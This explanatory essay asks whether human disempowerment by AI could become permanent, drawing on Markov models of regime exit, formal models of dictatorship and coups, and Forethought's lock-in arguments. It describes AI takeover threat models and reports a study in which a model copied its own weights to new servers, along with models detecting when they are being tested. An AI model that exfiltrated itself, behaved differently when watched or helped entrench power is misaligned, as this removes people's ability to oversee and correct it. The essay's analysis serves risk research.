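# Control over the means of reversal and whether human disempowerment by AI would be permanent

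## What makes a loss of power irreversible

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means that most or all humans lose effective influence over the institutions and systems they depend on. Disempowered people could be healthy and even well off, yet have no say in which laws hold or whether the systems that run the economy keep running. The power they lose might go to AI systems or to other people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of a group of humans who use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else.

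Groups often lose power, and many get it back. The claim about permanence is that a loss becomes irreversible when the winning side also controls whatever could undo it, including computing power, enforcement, information and the rules by which people contest power. Permanence may also depend on whether people could still run things without AI if they got the chance. Writers on AI use "irreversible" for several different situations, so much depends on which one they mean.

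### Being weaker and being stuck

A party that loses an election keeps its members, its donors and a date for the next vote, so its loss of power is not permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have also lost, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not meet this definition, and neither does a temporary interruption of control. People delegate decisions every day while keeping the ability to change the instructions or take the job back, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the danger begins when people lose that ability.

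It also matters who has lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that it is always relative to somebody and to some level of goal. For example, a ministry could lose control of its benefits software but keep control of its budget, and a whole population could lose control of both while the minister's circle keeps both.

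In a middle case between weakness and impossibility, recovery is possible but nobody attempts it because it costs too much. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once the human capacity to contest AI-run governance falls below a threshold, rebuilding it has to compete for investment with highly optimised AI systems, and recovery becomes infeasible "not through design but through economics". In the short run this looks the same as impossibility. But a restoration that no one would fund in a calm decade may attract funding after a disaster, or once the people in charge start to treat everyone else badly. High cost is better understood as lowering the chance of recovery in any given year, and that chance can rise again.

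The philosopher William MacAskill discusses lasting losses of power in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. In some of the futures that worry him most, the powerful could change course at any time but never do, and nobody else can. So he prefers a definition of *lock-in* that doesn't mention escape, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). On their definition, a feature of the long-term future is locked in at some moment if it was notably uncertain before and far fewer possibilities have a serious chance afterwards. Lock-in is therefore broader than permanent disempowerment. It would include human extinction and might include the lasting entrenchment of a good constitution.

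### Absorbing states and exit rates

A Markov chain gives a clearer description of being "stuck". It models something that moves between a set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. The simplest version here has an *open* state, in which power can change hands, and a *closed* state, in which one side holds it. Each year the closed state ends with probability *p*, called the exit rate, and otherwise continues.

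If *p* is zero, the closed state is an *absorbing state*, meaning that it can never be left once entered. If *p* is above zero, the chance of still being in the closed state after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average wait for an exit is 1/*p* years. An annual exit rate of 2% means an average wait of 50 years, and one of 0.1% means a thousand. A state with a thousand-year average wait is a *near-absorbing state*, meaning that it can end, but so rarely or slowly that it is permanent for practical purposes. The term comes from *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), which uses it for human skills that have withered through reliance on AI and that people could in principle relearn, but very slowly.

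The simple chain assumes that the exit rate stays the same from year to year, but a side that has just won power will usually try to lower it. Suppose the exit rate is 2% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances add up to only 4%, so the probability that the closed state *ever* ends is about 4%. A loss of power can therefore be permanent, with high probability, even if exit remains possible in every year.

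### The thesis

The thesis is that *a power state is absorbing if every route out of it requires something the dominant side controls*. The dominant side is whoever holds the most power in that state, whether AI systems, the people who command them or a ruling party. A means of reversal is anything others could use to undo that distribution of power.

Taken literally, the thesis needs two further conditions. The dominant side must be able to block every attempt at reversal indefinitely, and it must always want to. A ruler who controls elections can still permit a fair one. Forethought allows for this when it describes an institution that is stable against everything except certain people's decisions. A dominant side is also rarely a single mind, and its members may fall out. Where control is imperfect or the will to use it can weaken, the exit rate is small but positive, and the state is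 at most near-absorbing. Much of the disagreement over permanence is about whether AI could make both the control and the will to use it fully reliable.

The four means of reversal are easiest to see in examples.

A company can stop an AI system by cutting power to the servers it runs on, as long as the company knows where all the copies are and controls those machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, describes a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity.

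*Enforcement.* Soldiers can refuse a government's order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and a government whose soldiers refuse is in trouble. The AI company Anthropic uses this example in the document that sets out the intended character of its model Claude. According to the passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If machines take over the soldiers' work, somebody will choose whether those machines can refuse such orders.

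People can't reverse a loss of power they haven't noticed. Developers test models before release partly to learn whether the models would resist correction, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

*The rules of contest* are the laws and procedures that determine who may challenge for power, how they may do so, and who judges the result. A governing party that appoints the election commission can have its strongest opponent removed from the ballot. This happens in what political scientists call competitive authoritarian regimes, where elections are real but unfair.

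The fifth condition differs from the others because the dominant side need not control it. People might regain control of the servers and the army, access to the facts, and the vote, yet be unable to switch off the AI systems because nobody could run the power grid or the hospitals without them. Small-scale signs of such a loss of skill already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which clinicians who had spent several months with AI-assisted diagnosis were worse at detecting tumours without it.

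### Four routes out: an illustration

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a population has four independent routes back to influence, one through each means of reversal, and that each has a 2% chance of success in any year. The chance that all four fail in a given year is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, so the exit rate is about 7.8% a year and the average wait is about 13 years. The dominant side then closes the routes one at a time.

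| Routes still open | Exit rate per year | Average wait | Chance of no exit in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8% | 13 years | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 17 years | 5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 25 years | 13% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 50 years | 36% |
| 0 | 0% | infinite | 100% |

The first closure adds about four years to the population's wait, and the third adds 25. The fourth makes the wait permanent. If this picture were right, keeping even one poor route open would matter a great deal.

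The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the four routes succeed independently of one another. Four chances of 2% can add up to at most 8%, so the 7.8% in the table is already close to the maximum. If the routes tend to succeed in the same years, the exit rate is lower. If they only ever succeed together, it is 2%, the same as for a single route.

The routes to reversal are likely to succeed or fail together, because most of them need enforcement at some point. A side that gains firm control of enforcement has therefore partly closed the other routes, even if it does nothing else to block them. A court can order the closure of a data centre, but somebody has to get past the guards. A journalist who uncovers a fraud has to stay out of prison long enough to publish it, and the winner of an election has to be able to enter the building. Suppose every route requires the enforcers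 to stand aside, and they do so in one year out of a hundred. Then the exit rate can't exceed 1% a year, and the average wait is at least a century, however many other routes there are and however promising each looks by itself.

The same dependence can help the losing side. An army that changes sides may free the courts, broadcasters and elections within days. So a closed state that depends on enforcement can look solid for decades and then end suddenly, which makes its exit rate hard to judge from outside.

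### Who calls the loss irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) use the most cautious wording. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that AI could displace people step by step from economic, cultural and political life, resulting in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. "Effectively" allows for a near-absorbing state as well as an absorbing one, although the same sentence also refers to "permanent disempowerment". Other works reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) use no such qualifier. Bengio and colleagues warn of an irreversible loss of human control, and Dung offers a four-premise argument for humanity's permanent disempowerment by 2100. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that, because no one can prove a model correct in every context,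 the whole field of AI safety should centre on keeping irreversible power behind several layers of procedural and technical limits.

The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control changed between its 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, described AI systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording is more definite, but it groups cases where control could be regained at extreme cost with cases where it could not be regained at all. The 2026 edition's main discussion covers only *active* loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight. Loss through over-reliance, which the report calls passive, is partly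 covered elsewhere. The report also notes that experts disagree widely and that some find such scenarios implausible.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for loss of control, which is that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a loss can be reversible and proposes rating cases separately for severity and persistence. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the example. The paper excludes disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so its scheme has no clear place for the case considered here, in which people survive but never regain influence.

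### What would count as evidence

How long a regime has lasted is weak evidence that it is permanent. With an exit rate of 2% a year, a closed state has a 55% chance of lasting thirty years, so an observer who finds one regime still in place after three decades can't tell whether the state is near-absorbing or has lasted by chance. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about civilisational collapse: failure to recover by some date doesn't prove permanence, and a claim of permanence needs evidence about why restoration would remain unavailable. Pooling cases gives stronger evidence. If no regime of a certain type fell in 3,000 regime-years of observation, the exit rate would very probably be below 0.1% a year. But no count can establish that the rate is zero, because that requires an argument about mechanism.

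The thesis would therefore be supported if exit rates fell as a dominant side gained more of the means of reversal, and fell further than the table predicts. The extra fall would show one means closing off the others. A demonstration that some technology lets rulers do without the people whose cooperation they have always needed would also support it. Cases in which one side held all four means and lost power anyway would count against the thesis, and examples of people rebuilding a lost capability within a few years would weaken the case for the fifth condition.

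Past rulers relied on human soldiers, clerks and informers, all of whom could refuse orders, defect or grow old. Historical rates of exit from such rule apply to automated enforcement only if it has similar weaknesses. Whether it would is disputed, and more historical data cannot settle the question.

The thesis also risks being circular. Its defenders can explain any recovery by saying that the losing side must have controlled something after all. Sometimes that will be true, but if they say it every time, "control" means "whatever prevents recovery", and the thesis is true by definition and predicts nothing. A fair test has to establish who controls the servers, the police, the news and the electoral rules before anyone knows how the contest ends.

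## Models of rulers who become impossible to remove

Political scientists have built many formal models of dictatorship, which derive results from stated assumptions about each side's power, information and options. One comes close to the thesis. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) describes a dictator who cannot govern alone and shares power with a group of allies, the ruling coalition. No court can enforce the terms, so if he takes more than his share, the allies can punish him only by staging a coup.

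### How a ruler becomes established

The dictator can gain power at his allies' expense in small steps. He might put a loyal officer in charge of the capital's garrison, or create a police unit that reports only to him. The allies may not see these moves clearly, and can't always tell a routine appointment from a grab for power. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), summarising Svolik's argument, notes that allies who feel threatened become more willing to risk a coup. But if the allies miss a move or let it pass, any later coup is less likely to succeed.

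Suppose, for illustration, that a successful coup is worth 10 to the allies, attempting one subtracts 2 whether or not it succeeds, and staying quiet while the dictator cheats them is worth 3. (If he keeps to the bargain, they get 5, so they have no reason to rebel.) An attempt with probability *q* of success is worth 10*q* − 2 on average, which exceeds 3 only if *q* is above one half.

At the start *q* is 0.6 and a coup is worth 4, so the allies would launch one if they caught the dictator cheating, and he knows it. Then he takes a step they don't notice, and *q* falls to 0.5, where a coup is worth exactly as much as staying silent. After a second hidden step *q* is 0.4 and a coup is worth 2. Even if the allies now discover everything he has done, rebelling would leave them worse off than staying silent, so the threat of a coup no longer restrains him. He can also start to pay them less,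 since anything above 2 will keep them quiet, and if *q* falls to 0.2 he doesn't have to pay them at all.

Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten removal and *established* once they can't. He uses the distinction to explain why dictators' tenures vary so much in length. The shift from one to the other need not be visible. The allies in the example lost the ability to make that threat between two events they didn't notice, and an outsider would have seen no change.

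"Established" is a narrower condition than "absorbing" because it means only that one group can no longer use one means of removal. An established ruler can still die, lose a war or face a popular uprising, so his yearly chance of leaving power stays above zero. A successful coup would hand power to a few generals or party bosses, which does little for a population that already had no influence.

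Hidden steps probably explain only part of how rulers become impossible to remove. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, objects that research that built on Svolik's 2012 book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, treats a strongman's rise as a failure by the elites around him and neglects his own strategy. She argues that rulers seize power piece by piece, choosing moves that make stronger moves possible later. Using data on 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004, she fitted a Markov model whose states are strategies of consolidation. She found that a leader's current strategy depended on his earlier ones more than outside circumstances could explain.

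One of her examples is Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia. From the mid-1980s he increased his control over a ruling party known for its firm collective rules by making personal appointments, changing those rules and creating policy channels that bypassed the party. By the crisis of 1997–99 he could depose his deputy. Much of this must have been visible to party insiders. An ally who sees every step may still tolerate each one if it looks too small to justify a coup and might be the last.

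### When better information helps the allies

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik argue that if the problem is that allies can't see what the ruler is doing, rules that force him to act openly should help. In their model, the ruler holds a share λ of all power and needs a coalition with a share κ to govern, so he recruits just enough allies to reach κ. A rival coalition without him also needs κ, and can reach it only if a fraction (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ) of his allies change sides.

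Each ally privately hears a slightly different account of what a challenger would give her. She joins the rebellion if the offer exceeds that fraction times the sum of her current pay and the punishment for a failed attempt. The table applies these formulas to a country where governing requires 60% of all power, the ruler pays each ally 3, and the punishment is 2.

| Ruler's own share of power | Share of allies who must defect | Offer needed to win an ally over |
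|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 67% | 3.3 |
| 40% | 100% | 5.0 |

A ruler who holds more than 40% can't be replaced, because no coalition that excludes him can govern, even if all his allies desert him. But he still needs allies to govern until he holds 60%. Between 40% and 60%, his allies could bring the government to a halt but couldn't replace it. Boix and Svolik confine their analysis to rulers below the 40% line (or its equivalent for other values of κ), where replacement is still feasible.

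Only the ruler knows how much money there is to share, so when he reports a bad year and pays his allies nothing, he may be lying. The allies can deter lies only by considering rebellion every time they go unpaid, which means honest rulers face rebellions too. If one year in five is bad and such rebellions succeed half the time, an honest ruler has a 10% chance of being overthrown in any year. Regular councils, spending reviews and fixed rules of membership let the allies check his report. In the model, this removes the danger to an honest ruler and makes it easier for both sides to keep to the bargain.

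But information about a ruler's cheating restrains him only if his supporters are willing to act on it. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) shows this limit in a simple version of Roger Myerson's model of the same problem. A leader has two supporters. Suppose that helping him costs each of them 2, his survival is worth 2.5 to each of them, office is worth 5 to him, and he has promised each a wage of 1.5. If one supporter leaves, he survives with some probability that measures his strength. When that probability is below 70%, he keeps his promises even without an institution to enforce them, because losing one supporter is too dangerous. Between 70% and 80%, he would cheat one of them unless an institution such as a legislature let both see it and leave together. Above 80%, the institution no longer restrains him, because each supporter does better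 by staying even if the other has left, since more than 80% of 2.5 is more than the cost of 2.

Boix and Svolik find the same pattern in the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Its formal rules stayed essentially unchanged after the purges of 1936–38, but Stalin now decided who attended, when they met and what they discussed. Meetings were often late at night, with no record. His associates regained some independence during the Second World War, and he attacked them as soon as the war ended. Between 1950 and 1952, as his health failed and he left Moscow more often, the inner group met without him about forty times a year, with regular procedures and agendas. Collective leadership returned to the Politburo after his death in 1953. Boix and Svolik chose this case to illustrate their theory, so its good fit gives the theory only modest support. The case does show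 that Stalin's colleagues couldn't remove him and that his concentration of power didn't outlast him.

Mexico, the other historical case, shows that a regime can become more durable while its leaders become easier to replace. More than fifty presidents held office in the first four decades after independence in 1821, and many were forced out. After the founding of a national ruling party in 1929, a new president took over every six years without violence, but this turnover did not give Mexicans outside the party a way to regain power, and authoritarian rule lasted for decades.

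### Legal power and actual power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson study the people outside the coalition. They distinguish legal power, which the rules assign to someone, from actual power, which comes from the ability to fight, strike or protest. In their 2006 model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can threaten revolution only from time to time. During a threat, the elite promises to redistribute wealth, but the majority knows the elite will have no reason to continue once the threat passes. So the majority uses its temporary actual power to demand the vote, a lasting legal power that lets it set policy even when there is no threat of revolution, because it outnumbers the elite.

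The elite can still take the vote back by staging a coup, but it then suffers losses from the violence. The prospect of those losses protects legal power after the crowds have dispersed. A technology that made them small would therefore weaken democracy in this model even if no law changed. If the technology also let the elite put down any revolution, the elite would have no reason to concede the vote in the first place.

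In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) say a deal shares power only if it divides the spoils and gives the weaker party a way to punish the other side for breaking it. Otherwise they call it a pure spoils transfer. Their example is the bargain in oil-rich states such as Saudi Arabia, where citizens receive well-paid public jobs and give up political organisation. A population that lived comfortably on payments from an AI-run economy, with no way to punish whoever stopped the payments, would have the same kind of deal.

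Adding the missing sanction is difficult. Where institutions are weak, the ruler can ignore them, so a promise to share power through them isn't credible. The weaker party then needs its own means of coercion, such as troops or a post in the security services. These would also help it overthrow the ruler, so he has a reason to refuse to grant them. Meng and colleagues conclude that dictators share power only under specific conditions, one of which is that the challenger can already punish a ruler who refuses to share it.

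### Promises from the side that is getting stronger

All of these bargains face what political scientists call a *commitment problem*. A promise is worthless if the person who made it will later have a reason to break it and nothing to fear from doing so. James Fearon used the idea in 1995 to explain why states go to war when both would do better with a settlement, and Robert Powell, who co-wrote *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, developed it for cases where power shifts quickly.

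Suppose two sides have 10 units to divide this year and another 10 next year. A war costs each side 1 unit, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining side would win a war this year with probability 0.6, but next year with probability only 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 to the declining side. If it waits, a war next year will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the rising side will have no reason to leave it anything. The rising side can offer at most 10 units this year, which is less than 11, so the declining side fights. Both would do better under a peace that gave the declining side 12 units over the two years, since the rising side would get 8 instead of the 7 it expects from war. But the rising side would have to pay at least 2 of those 12 units next year, and nobody could enforce that payment.

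A promise to return power after an emergency has the same structure. A government might take control of a country's AI systems during a crisis and sincerely intend to give it up afterward. Whoever is in charge when the crisis ends will decide again whether to do so, and the promise binds them only if somebody can punish them for breaking it. Gehlbach and colleagues list similar cases among dictators, such as a ruler who offers the army privileges for crushing a revolt and withdraws them once the revolt is over.

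This reasoning favours early resistance, because a side that expects to lose its leverage should use it while it lasts. In Svolik's model, the ruler's allies don't resist early because they don't see the shift in power in time. A visible transfer of power may therefore provoke a fight that a hidden one would avoid, so a side that wants permanent control has a reason to hide it.

### Afraid of what would follow

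People sometimes leave an arrangement they dislike in place even though they have the power to undo it. Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained one reason in a 2008 model, which Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate with small numbers. Each member of a ruling group has a certain amount of power, and any subgroup with more power than the rest can eliminate them and divide the spoils. But nobody can commit to stopping there, so members may leave the group intact for fear of being eliminated next.

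In a group of two, the stronger member eliminates the weaker. A group of three with powers 3, 4 and 5 is stable. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because he would be eliminated next. If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the original three eliminate him even though he is the strongest, because their combined power is 12 and they can trust one another to stop once he is gone.

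If a fifth member with power 20 is added, the group of five is stable. The other four could outweigh him by 22 to 20, but only if the member with power 10 joined them, and that member would be removed next. He therefore protects the fifth member, even though he might like to see him fall. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest thinking of the fifth member as Stalin. The member with power 10 is then Lavrentii Beria, whom his Politburo colleagues removed soon after Stalin died.

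In a 2012 paper, the same three economists extended the idea to constitutions. People with the power to change the rules may reject a reform that would benefit them today if they expect it to lead to further changes that leave them worse off. This fear could protect a decent constitution as well as a tyranny. The models assume that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is and can work out each later step. A real conspirator might misjudge the odds and strike anyway, so the arrangement in the example would be less stable in practice than in the model.

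### Replacing the ageing ruler with AI

These models are about human dictators, who grow old, rely on other people and must eventually leave power to somebody. Some of the results depend on those facts.

Ageing ended Stalin's control, and in the five-member example a single death is enough to upset a stable group. Unlike an AI system that held power itself, a person who commanded AI systems would age, unless medicine changed that, and his heirs could quarrel over control of the systems as they might over an army. The expectation that even an established ruler's power eventually passes to others therefore applies much better to human rulers with AI than to AI rulers. Even so, AI systems might have something like succession, if each generation has to decide whether to hand power to a more capable one.

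A ruler faces the threat of a coup because he needs helpers. In Boix and Svolik's terms, machines that gave the ruler power directly would raise his own share of power above the amount needed to govern. He would then have no allies, and councils that made his actions visible would inform people who had no way to punish him. Several other limits on dictators would also disappear. Gehlbach and colleagues cite models in which an army strong enough to suppress the public can also make demands of the ruler or overthrow him, and others in which his lieutenants may betray him. All of this assumes that AI systems would never defect, which is disputed.

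Svolik's mechanism applies most directly to the period before that, while a ruler or company still needs engineers, officers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. Each task that machines take over lowers the chance that a refusal would succeed. These people may not know which task made the chance too low to justify the risk of refusing.

An unageing ruler might be more reliable than a mortal one, but only while others can still remove him. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler keeps his bargain with his allies if he cares enough about the future he would lose in a rebellion, and a ruler who expects to last for centuries has more to lose. In one case with working institutions, four years in five are good and the allies receive 40% of the benefits. If a rebellion would succeed half the time, the ruler keeps his promise as long as he values next year at least 63% as much as this one. If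 it would succeed one time in ten, that threshold rises to 89%. If it would never succeed, no amount of patience is enough, so an unageing ruler would have no more reason than a mortal one to keep his word.

The commitment problem arises whenever power shifts and no outside authority can enforce a promise, even if the ruler does not age or depend on helpers. AI could make the shift larger and faster, and the only condition it might remove is the lack of an outside authority. If engineers could build systems that reliably enforced an agreement even against the people who commanded them, a promise to return power could become credible, but the same systems could also enforce a promise never to return it.

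The logic of fear also applies, provided that several parties hold power. A group of states or companies might together be able to dismantle a dominant AI system but hold back because each member expects one of the others to take the system's place. Such a stalemate could last much longer than it did in the Kremlin, because there would be no deaths to upset the balance.

Rulers can also lose power through their own mistakes, which doesn't depend on old age or disloyalty. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, study dictators who brought about their own downfall through disastrous decisions, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. But a blunder removes a ruler only if somebody else is strong enough to take advantage of it. A dominant side with no rivals at home or abroad could make equally bad mistakes and stay in power.

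### Conditions and likelihoods

A model can show that removal fails if certain conditions hold, and it can reveal conditions that are easy to miss, such as the difference between irreplaceable and self-sufficient rulers in the table above. It can't show how often those conditions hold. The thresholds in this section's examples depend on assumed payoffs, such as what a general expects to gain from a coup, which nobody can observe.

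Gehlbach and colleagues hoped to organise their review around one general model of dictatorship, but found this impossible because the field consists of separate models of particular mechanisms. A result that holds when secrecy is the main problem may not hold when the main problem is fear of the next ruler.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, try to close part of the gap by fitting a coup model to data. In the model, whether potential plotters attempt a coup depends on whether they would gain from the regime's fall. An attempt succeeds if the share who take part is at least as large as the regime's strength. A strength of 1 means that everyone would have to join, and above 1 no coup can succeed, however many people want it.

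A country may have no coups because its officers are content or because its ruler cannot be removed, and the absence of coups alone doesn't show which. According to Baker and colleagues, coup attempts have become rarer over time, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly steady. Stronger regimes could explain the decline, but so could weaker motives or changes in what plotters know. Choosing between these explanations requires data on attempts and outcomes as well as theory. There are not yet any attempts or outcomes to model for rule that depends on AI instead of soldiers and officials.

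## Arguments that advanced AI could close every way back

In the models above, a dictator always needs other people, and most ways of removing him depend on that need. Several writers have asked what would happen if AI meant that a government or company no longer needed people. Others argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. Both arguments are about AI systems that don't exist yet, so they rely on reasoning about what such systems could do, and some steps in that reasoning are much stronger than others.

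### An institution that needs no one's help

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed version in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They imagine an institution, perhaps a world government, whose military and economic dominance nobody contests. They argue that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. To do so, it would have to remember the goal, stay committed to it, and stop anyone from interfering.

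The easiest part of closing every way back is remembering the founder's goal. A founder with AGI could leave a mind that understands the goal in detail and can judge cases the founder never foresaw. The people who wrote the Bible left only a text, so nobody can ask them what they think of a new technology.

The institution can also correct errors in digital copies by comparing them. Suppose each copy of a stored item has an independent 1% chance of damage over some period, after which the institution restores every copy to match the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong about one time in 3,400, and with five, about one time in 100,000. An earthquake could damage several copies at once, so the institution would spread them around the world. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the goal.

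But error correction can't prevent a change of mind. An AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might alter how it understands its goal, as happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original system whenever a hard decision arises, briefing them in different ways, and letting them vote. An institution that feared such drift enough could forbid the kinds of inquiry that cause it, or halt technological progress entirely. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step of their argument less certain than the others because they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

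The step also assumes a solution to the *alignment problem*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. A dominant institution would face an easy version because it could ban less careful competitors and so use slow, expensive methods. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, in which case people would still not regain power.

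The last step, preventing interference, matters most for reversal. Strikes, tax revolts, resignations and desertions all work by withholding something. If AI systems generate the electricity, run the factories and staff the army, the institution loses nothing when people stop cooperating. In the terms of Meng and colleagues, the population would have lost every sanction that consists of refusing to help. People could then harm the institution only by acting against it, such as by attacking a data centre, and it can watch for that.

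This conclusion depends on the word "every" in the definition of AGI. If AI does 99% of the work but only human crews can repair high-voltage transformers, those crews can still stop the institution from functioning. The ruler can pay them well or threaten them, but he still needs them, so the models of coalitions and coups apply again on a smaller scale. Leverage therefore might not decline smoothly as automation spreads, because a small group could keep much of it until very late and then lose it all at once.

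### What it would have to control, and the cost

The institution could assign one AI system to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimated the cost in 2022, when eight A100 chips, a type then common in AI data centres, rented for about $10 an hour. Together, they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. The world had only enough such chips to run a few million human-level systems, but the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, depending on the period and the measure. The table shows what these figures imply for eight billion people.

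| Price of computing | Cost per person per year | Cost for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 price | $88,000 | $700 trillion |
| After a 6-fold fall | $15,000 | $117 trillion |
| After a 36-fold fall | $2,400 | $19 trillion |
| After a 300-fold fall | $290 | $2 trillion |

At 2022 prices, universal surveillance would have cost about seven times world economic output. If prices fell at the slow historical rate, the cost would drop to about a fifth of that output in two decades, and at the fast rate it would drop to about a fiftieth in one. An economy run by AGI would probably also be far larger. It is therefore plausible that universal surveillance will become affordable, though this depends on future prices and growth.

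Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could manage with much less, although they call this part of their argument speculative. It would have to control access to military capabilities, including any weapon that could destroy its facilities everywhere at once. It would also have to stop people from escaping its reach, which in the long run means preventing unauthorised settlements in space, where a rival could grow. It might have to suppress some ideas too. Human dictators censor because their soldiers and officials could be persuaded to change sides. Reliably loyal AI systems would remove that reason, but the institution might still need to suppress arguments that could destabilise the systems or ideas for new technologies that could threaten them.

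Courts, newspapers and elections don't appear on this list. An institution whose enforcers never change sides can tolerate a hostile press.

The three name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty. A flaw in software that runs everywhere could bring down a centralised world but not a divided one. The calculation about copies assumes that they fail independently, but five copies on five continents offer little protection if one attack works on all of them. An institution could guard against this by running several different systems, but it would then have to keep them all working towards the same goal.

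### Constitutions enforced by AI

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how a government might apply these ideas to law. The government would train an AGI that understands a constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. It would build all its military and police machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that don't. It would keep copies of the AGI in many locations and from time to time start up the original to check that later versions still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret what they wrote.

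A single country could do this at home without dominating the world. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty in this way if each could verify that the other's military AI would comply with it. MacAskill thinks future methods of reading a model's aims from its weights could make such checks possible.

People change ordinary constitutions by amending them, appointing judges who read them differently, or disobeying them. AI enforcement could block all of these except formal amendment, so the amendment clause would matter much more. The system would protect people's ability to reverse a loss of power, even against an army, if a majority of voters could change any article, but it would protect the governing party if only that party could propose changes. Drafting mistakes would also be harder to work around, since officials could no longer ignore a foolish rule.

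MacAskill also describes a regime in which rulers choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps eventually of human children, so that society is filled with beings who sincerely approve of them. He thinks dictatorship after AGI is more likely to take this form than to rely on watching a resentful population. Such a regime wouldn't need to block any means of reversal, since its subjects might never use them even if they had access to them all.

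None of this has to work perfectly from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for ten years, then use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. It leads to permanence only if each stage is safer than the last, as well as longer. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. After ten stages, more than 10,000 years have passed, but their chance of still being in power is only 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk per stage also halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

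MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover. But he writes in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, that he is "not very confident" the events he describes will happen.

### Losing power without a seizure

In the arguments so far, somebody deliberately seeks lasting control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of the position paper, that people could lose their influence even if nobody seeks such control.

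Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because the institutions depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A business that wants customers therefore has to produce things people like. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it educates them and keeps them reasonably content. Ideas have also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

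AI could weaken each of these ties. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to do the same or shrink. A government that taxes AI companies depends less on having prosperous citizens. AI systems could write, select and spread ideas among themselves. At each step people make a sensible choice, and anyone who refuses falls behind those who don't.

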